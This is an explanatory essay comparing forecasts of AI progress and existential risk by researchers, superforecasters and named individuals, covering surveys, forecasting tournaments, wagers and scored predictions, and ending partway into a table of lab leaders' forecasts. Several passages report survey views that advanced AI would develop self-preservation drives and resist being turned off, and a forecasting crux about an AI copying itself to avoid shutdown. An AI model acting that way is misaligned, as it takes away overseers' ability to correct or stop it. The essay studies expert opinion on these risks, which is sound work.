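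Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could routinely produce theorems worth publishing in top journals. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 and a Le Monde headline in which a mathematician says of OpenAI, "They have annihilated my field of research". The forecast already looks far too late, although the survey's milestone also requires AI to choose the theorems itself.

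Forecasts of physical work and whole occupations did not follow this pattern. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, but respondents in later surveys gave a later date. They gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues had asked about in 2016. Part of that shift is an artefact, because respondents could not forecast dates that had already passed.

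These errors concern capability, which practitioners should know best. But many respondents worked on other branches of AI, and a vision researcher has no special knowledge of how well a language model will do at mathematics.

### Field's two camps

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is based on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference. It received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from machine learning and AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

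The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave more priority to safety. Industry staff agreed most that catastrophic risks were overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers.

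Field's summary reports that 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though the detailed results give 77. This is broad support for a weak statement. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and a person could agree with both statements without contradiction.

The summary also says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea Russell had defended against LeCun. In the detailed results, however, 21 per cent knew the term fairly well or well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so more than 21 per cent must have heard of it. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term, and 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation.

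Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

The link could equally run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety and to learn its vocabulary. A career in AI safety could also produce both. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Suppose that safety researchers make up a tenth of the sample and know the term two standard deviations better than everyone else. On the question of overstated risk,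 Field's safety researchers scored about 1.5 standard deviations below the others. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation over the whole sample would still be:

*0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × (−1.5) = −0.27*

About ten people could therefore account for the whole effect.

Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from selection. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, which is mild evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people reached this stage, too few to detect a small effect, and reading for five minutes does not give someone knowledge of a field.

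### Researchers and the public

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), and compared some of the answers with 2023 polls of the British public. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later.

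When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent) and misuse (10 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

The result does not contradict the 5 per cent median that Grace and colleagues reported, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The size of each category also depends on how the coders divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories come to about 10 per cent, close to the share for the most common worry, though the coders may have put some answers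 in more than one category.

O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that the people closest to AI are more uncertain about it than people further from it, much as Collins and Evans would expect. Their data support this only weakly, because more than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey did not compare people who build frontier models with people who study something else.

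### Objections to the surveys

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. The second complaint is true of the question about long-run outcomes, but the questions directly about extinction did not require this assumption, and slightly more respondents gave high answers to them.

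Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. One version named a cause, human inability to control AI, but did not describe the systems or the steps leading to disaster. Respondents may have imagined very different events, so an average of their answers has no clear meaning. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

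Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding, some of which had come from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace answered that her colleagues held varied views and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. The published questions and data are a better answer, because anyone can check them for bias.

Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher who worked on "Stochastic Parrots", questioned who had answered the survey. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often did the same. She also said the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but those who did gave answers on extinction much like everyone else's. Industry's share of respondents was 61 per cent of its share of non-respondents. This gap matters more when someone cites the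 survey as evidence of what people building AI think.

Fifteen per cent of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and 58 per cent of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The share of all invited researchers who held that view could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if no non-respondents shared it (0.15 × 0.58), to 94 per cent, if they all did. Grace and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing the careers of respondents and non-respondents, and found mostly modest differences. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

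A self-selected audience gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard were asked a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent.

### What a survey can establish

Surveys are good evidence of how common a view is among researchers. Those by Grace and colleagues refute the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction, and Field's shows that many capable researchers barely know the terms used in AI safety. O'Donovan and colleagues show that extinction is not most researchers' first worry. Officials who are told that "the experts" agree with one side can check that claim against these results.

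The 5 per cent figure summarises opinions, and nobody has measured the risk itself. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Surveying more researchers reduces random error but does not correct a mistake that the whole profession shares. The figure is also old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark in November 2026, when it put the same question to 241 language models. Those models learned from human writing, so their agreement or disagreement with researchers adds little independent evidence.

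None of these surveys shows whether building AI improves a person's judgment of its risks. They include few people who train frontier models, and their questions, apart from those about milestones, concern events that have not happened. Testing judgment requires forecasts from named groups on questions that will soon have answers. Later projects such as the LEAP panel take this approach.

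## Superforecasters and domain experts compared

Philip Tetlock, who had shown how poorly political experts forecast, helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that collects predictions it can later score. Since 2022 it has put the same questions about AI to superforecasters and domain experts. The results mainly concern timing and catastrophe. They are less informative about practitioners, because a person could qualify as an AI expert without having built an AI system.

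### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The institute next combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's account of its reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

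The institute could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For questions about 2100, it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. It also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. People who predict others' answers well tend to be accurate over short periods, but nobody has shown that this holds over decades. The method also gives no extra reward to someone whose unusual view is right.

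In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave 12 per cent and the median superforecaster 2.1 per cent.

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and domain experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspected that people look for evidence for what they already think when there is little danger of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but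 not for the near future.

The institute found its experts through organisations working on existential risk, university departments, research labs, blogs and Twitter. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some of the AI experts worked on safety or policy, and the headline results do not separate people who had built AI systems from people who had studied them. The gap between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent therefore does not show how builders differ from everyone else. It may partly reflect the experts' decision to work on a danger in the first place.

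### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

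On AI, the two groups did differ. The institute examined the probabilities each group had given to four results that language models and other systems had achieved. The Brier scores in the table treat each result as either happening or not, and lower scores are better.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
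| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

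The olympiad scores come from this calculation:

*Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84*

*Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95*

A forecast of 50 per cent on all four questions would have scored 0.25, much better than either group. The experts, who had been recruited for their understanding of the technology, were less wrong than the superforecasters but still badly wrong.

The Brier score makes the difference on the olympiad look small, although the experts gave the result nearly four times the probability. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows the difference better. The ratios for the four results are about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying them gives about 65, but the four results would be 65 times as likely on the experts' view only if they were independent. They were not, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models lay behind most or all of them.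 If that single surprise explains all four, the right ratio is closer to that of one question, somewhere between 2 and 4, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

The climate forecasts suggest another explanation. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who expect a technology to advance quickly may be more likely to study it, and in AI they happened to be right.

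Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend, also did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Knowing the subject helps little on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing either group over the other.

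### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither side can therefore claim that the best forecasters in the tournament shared its view of how likely extinction is, and nobody can dismiss the worried experts as generally poor forecasters.

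The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk. The participants were all fairly good, so there was little difference in skill to measure, and 38 questions measure it roughly. Suppose that skill and risk estimates really had a correlation of 0.3, and that only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy reflected lasting skill, with the rest due to luck. The expected correlation in the data would be:

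*0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15*

With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 95% of the time, so the institute could have missed a real correlation of moderate size. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI, and four surprising results are too few to rank individuals by their judgment about AI.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does not make the domain experts' 3 per cent a better estimate of extinction risk than their own 0.38 per cent. It would if they had thought extinction unlikely mainly because they expected AI to develop slowly, but a smaller study found that expectations about the pace of AI were not the main source of disagreement.

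### The search for a decisive question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. Its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the 11 worried participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants. The institute chose people for their opinions, so the study cannot show what experts or superforecasters generally think, but it can show why intelligent people still disagree after hearing each other's arguments.

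The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, wrote, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 appeared.

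Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

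The figure is small partly because rational people should not expect new evidence to change their estimate on average. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks the test is equally likely to find the ability or not. If finding it would raise the estimate to 24 per cent, not finding it must lower the estimate to 16, so that the average stays at 20. Someone who expected the test to lower the estimate on average should have lowered it already. A question can still be decisive, but only if a person thinks either answer is quite possible and would revise the estimate a great deal after learning it.

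Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides changes on the sceptical side. A sceptic who moved from 0.12 to 0.48 per cent would quadruple their estimate but narrow the gap by only 0.36 percentage points. Unless a sceptic is almost completely converted, nearly all the narrowing has to come from the worried side.

Expectations about whether powerful AI would arrive explained little of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

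The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. The worried group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Experience of training neural networks would not show which starting point is better.

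Some sceptics also found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that 1 per cent and 25 per cent called for the same policy. People can therefore give very different probabilities of a catastrophe and still consider the risk unacceptable.

A later pilot study by METR and the institute found a similar pattern with even fewer people. Eight experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8 per cent. When told to assume that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters 18 per cent. But on extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' all below 0.5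 per cent, and assuming much faster AI progress did not close that gap.

METR was unusually open about the qualifications of its eight experts. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had done machine learning research. The other three qualified through experience of forecasting AI, so at most five could have been practitioners. The largest disagreement was about energy, disasters and how societies respond, and none of these qualifications helps much with those subjects.

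### Forecasts about biology

In 2025 the institute published a study of whether AI might help people cause an epidemic. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed an AI model could match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving.

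Most participants in both groups expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. Tests the institute arranged with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, indicated that an OpenAI model had already reached it by spring 2025. Biologists and generalists had both underestimated how soon AI could give expert advice to people without expert training. Knowing what made the test hard for people was not enough for the biologists to predict how long it would stay hard for AI.

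An expert who stood by both answers should have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent on learning of the result. That fivefold increase depends on an untested judgment. Good answers in a written test do not show how much a model would help a novice in practice, and the 1.5 per cent figure is only a forecast.

### A larger and more eminent panel

The institute answered some objections to its earlier samples with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and answers new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation and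 can win further prizes for accuracy.

The panel includes many more senior researchers than the 2022 tournament did. Of the computer scientists, 41 were professors, and ten were among the 200 most cited authors in AI. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But staff of leading AI labs made up 18 per cent of the institute's original list and only 8 per cent of those who answered the first survey, or fewer than thirty people. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 14 per cent of the list and 28 per cent of respondents.

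Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed. Weighting works only if the lab staff who answered think like those who did not. If the people closest to unreleased models were too busy to take part, or barred by secrecy rules, giving their colleagues' answers more weight would not recover the missing views.

Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists did not differ systematically in their forecasts. The organisers compared pairs of groups on every question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress, making 408 comparisons. Thirty-two of these, or 7.8 per cent, showed a difference that would arise by chance only one time in twenty. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the 32 may reflect small but real differences. But the same people answered many related questions,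 which makes an excess like this more likely to occur by chance.

This is some of the best available evidence on whether working in the AI industry changes what people expect from AI, and it suggests that the effect on their forecasts of timing and uptake is small. It does not yet measure accuracy, since groups with the same median forecast can still differ in how often their members are right. The "industry" group also includes people who do not train frontier models.

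Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they expected slightly less progress. Disagreement within each group was much larger than disagreement between the two. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. A quarter of the experts said 9 per cent or less and another quarter said 30 per cent or more, so a single economist's or engineer's forecast is a poor guide to what experts as a group expect.

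The panel expected much slower progress than the heads of frontier labs, some of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues first supported this by stating that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress. Readers noticed that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description in 2030, not how probable each outcome was.

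Two forecasters with different views could both answer 25 per cent. One might be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", while the other thinks there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will. The first thinks "rapid" has almost no chance of being the panel's most popular choice, and the second gives it a 25 per cent chance. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. The panel's other forecasts still support the claim that it expected slower progress than lab leaders did, but the 23 per cent figure is much weaker evidence for that claim than it first seemed.

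### The 2026 update

In April and May 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. Events seem to have brought the two groups closer together than four months of argument did in 2022, though this question was about AI's importance and not about extinction.

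On one measure, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below a given level. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, they forecast 3.5 and 3.4 hours respectively. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to both year-end forecasts.

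The panel still expected AGI to take decades. AGI here meant an AI system on sale that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

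The condition makes those dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. That person would reach even odds perhaps around 2057, since the experts placed a quarter of the conditional probability between 2050 and 2065.

### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP had also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved prize problems. In 2000 the institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert's forecast for 2040 was 60 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 per cent, and a quarter gave less than 30 per cent.

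About a year later, AI systems had proved two. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

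On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work towards a promising analogy, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The Lean version fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four separate machine checks, including one with an independently written checking program. All four finished by the next day and found no errors.

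The experts who gave AI a 60 per cent chance of success by 2040 allowed for success in 2026, because their forecast covers every year up to 2040. Someone who gives 60 per cent to each of ten unrelated events expects about six of them to happen, and some may happen early. If this question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 60 per cent will score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Showing that 60 per cent was a bad estimate would require many such forecasts, or evidence that the forecasters ignored in 2025.

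The result distinguishes better between members of the panel. On the 2040 question, a "yes" gives experts who forecast 81 per cent a score of about 0.04 and those who forecast 30 per cent a score of 0.49. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters. A "yes" by 2030 would count against both forecasts, giving each group a score of about 0.63.

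Other forecasters had named dates, and the proofs count more strongly against their forecasts. Metaculus (2024), a website where volunteers make predictions, asked when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a journal. In June 2026 the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and around 2035 just before it appeared, though he adds that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 per cent.

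None of LEAP's forecasts has been settled yet, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) accepted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been found and formally verified, but sought a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, which does not yet exist.

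Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule. He gave only 2 per cent for 2027, reasoning that a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, much higher than the panel's forecasts. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had no inside knowledge of AI and had considered how far to trust Hassabis, who did.

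His forecast of 2 per cent will almost certainly earn an excellent score, even though AI had proved two of the problems before 2027 began. The panel's forecast of 20 per cent for 2030 may also score well for reasons unrelated to AI. The award for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after the proof was published. If the Clay Mathematics Institute takes that long again, the question for 2030 will resolve as "no", and the median expert's score on it will be 0.04 instead of 0.63.

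## Predictions by builders and by outsiders compared

The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel grouped people who build AI with people who only study it. Forecasts by named individuals allow a clearer comparison of builders and outsiders, because anyone can look up what work the forecaster had done beforehand. Most of these forecasts are about timing, and some are about uptake.

### Steinhardt's contest

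In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks. One of them was MATH, a set of competition problems that his research group had released. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prize money by stating probabilities. They forecast results for June 2022 and each of the next three years.

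| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system in 2021 had scored 6.9 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points in ten months, and the actual gain was 43. They were slightly unlucky, since the record-breaking result came out on the day the forecast fell due. But their MMLU forecast failed too, and on both benchmarks the result fell outside the range they had considered 90 per cent likely.

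Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. When he first saw their forecasts, he was surprised that they predicted a score above 50 per cent on MATH by 2025, and he wrote that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have been further off still, but they left no figures, so nobody can check this. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

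In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, with his reasons, and did much better. The best MATH score rose to 69.6 per cent, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was also well inside the range he gave for it. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of news and could read his reasoning, but they again badly underestimated MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as he did.

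Steinhardt thought a difference in the experts' effort might explain much of the change. In the first year he compared the forecasters with experts' conversational remarks, and in the second with forecasts that experts had worked out and written down. Two benchmarks are too few to show that Steinhardt was the better forecaster, but the contrast is a good reason to give a researcher's offhand prediction little weight.

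One forecaster did not enter a forecast on the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Builders' greatest advantage in forecasting is often information they have promised not to reveal, so public contests probably understate what the best-informed builders could predict.

### The olympiad wager

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, looked for an event whose likelihood they disagreed on. They chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano, who had trained language models at OpenAI, put the chance below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky, who had never built such systems, put it above 16 per cent. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

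OpenAI announced a gold-medal result in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

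If the two forecasts count as exactly 8 and 16 per cent, the Brier scores are:

*Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85*

*Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71*

Yudkowsky's score was better than Christiano's, but both were far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so an observer who thought the wager a fair test should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view is the better one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, so Yudkowsky had much more to gain from the wager than to lose.

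Christiano had warned that it was not much of a test. He called his forecast an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said that neither man had studied the question carefully. He also gave only a 4 per cent chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less. In 2025, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems, all but the hardest by his definition.

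Christiano's forecast did not represent the builders' view either. He guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him, while a commenter in the same discussion said that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 8.6 per cent, very close to his figure. The wager is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the speed of AI progress, but it has no bearing on his claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

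### An essay about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo had a background in philosophy and had not yet worked at OpenAI when he published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote it as a story, making his best guess about 2022, then imagining what would follow in 2023, and so on to 2026.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Predictions about the technology were more accurate than predictions about society. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough.

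One verdict shows how rough the grading was. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and the grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), the interviewer described the same prediction to him as a mistake, since companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

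His best predictions were about how companies would use language models. He expected companies to stop relying on model size and instead let models work longer before answering, write notes to themselves and check one another's output. Companies now build both reasoning models and teams of agents this way. He also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and American limits on chip sales to China to come in 2024, though the limits came in 2022. He told Collier that he had asked at each stage what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. He did not need access to a lab, because the trends he extended were public.

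He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. His largest error, about propaganda, was predicting that AI would split the internet into separate networks for rival political groups.

Others have remembered the essay as more accurate than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", then withdraws "all" and lists several mistakes. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, had a reason to praise the earlier essay because he was helping to present Kokotajlo's new scenario. Even on the stricter count, an outsider got more than half of a detailed set of predictions right when few practitioners had published anything comparable.

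### What the heads of labs predicted

People who run frontier labs have inside knowledge, but they also need to impress investors and customers. The table lists six of their forecasts, each judged by what the forecaster said.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human next year. | End of 2025 | Wrong. |
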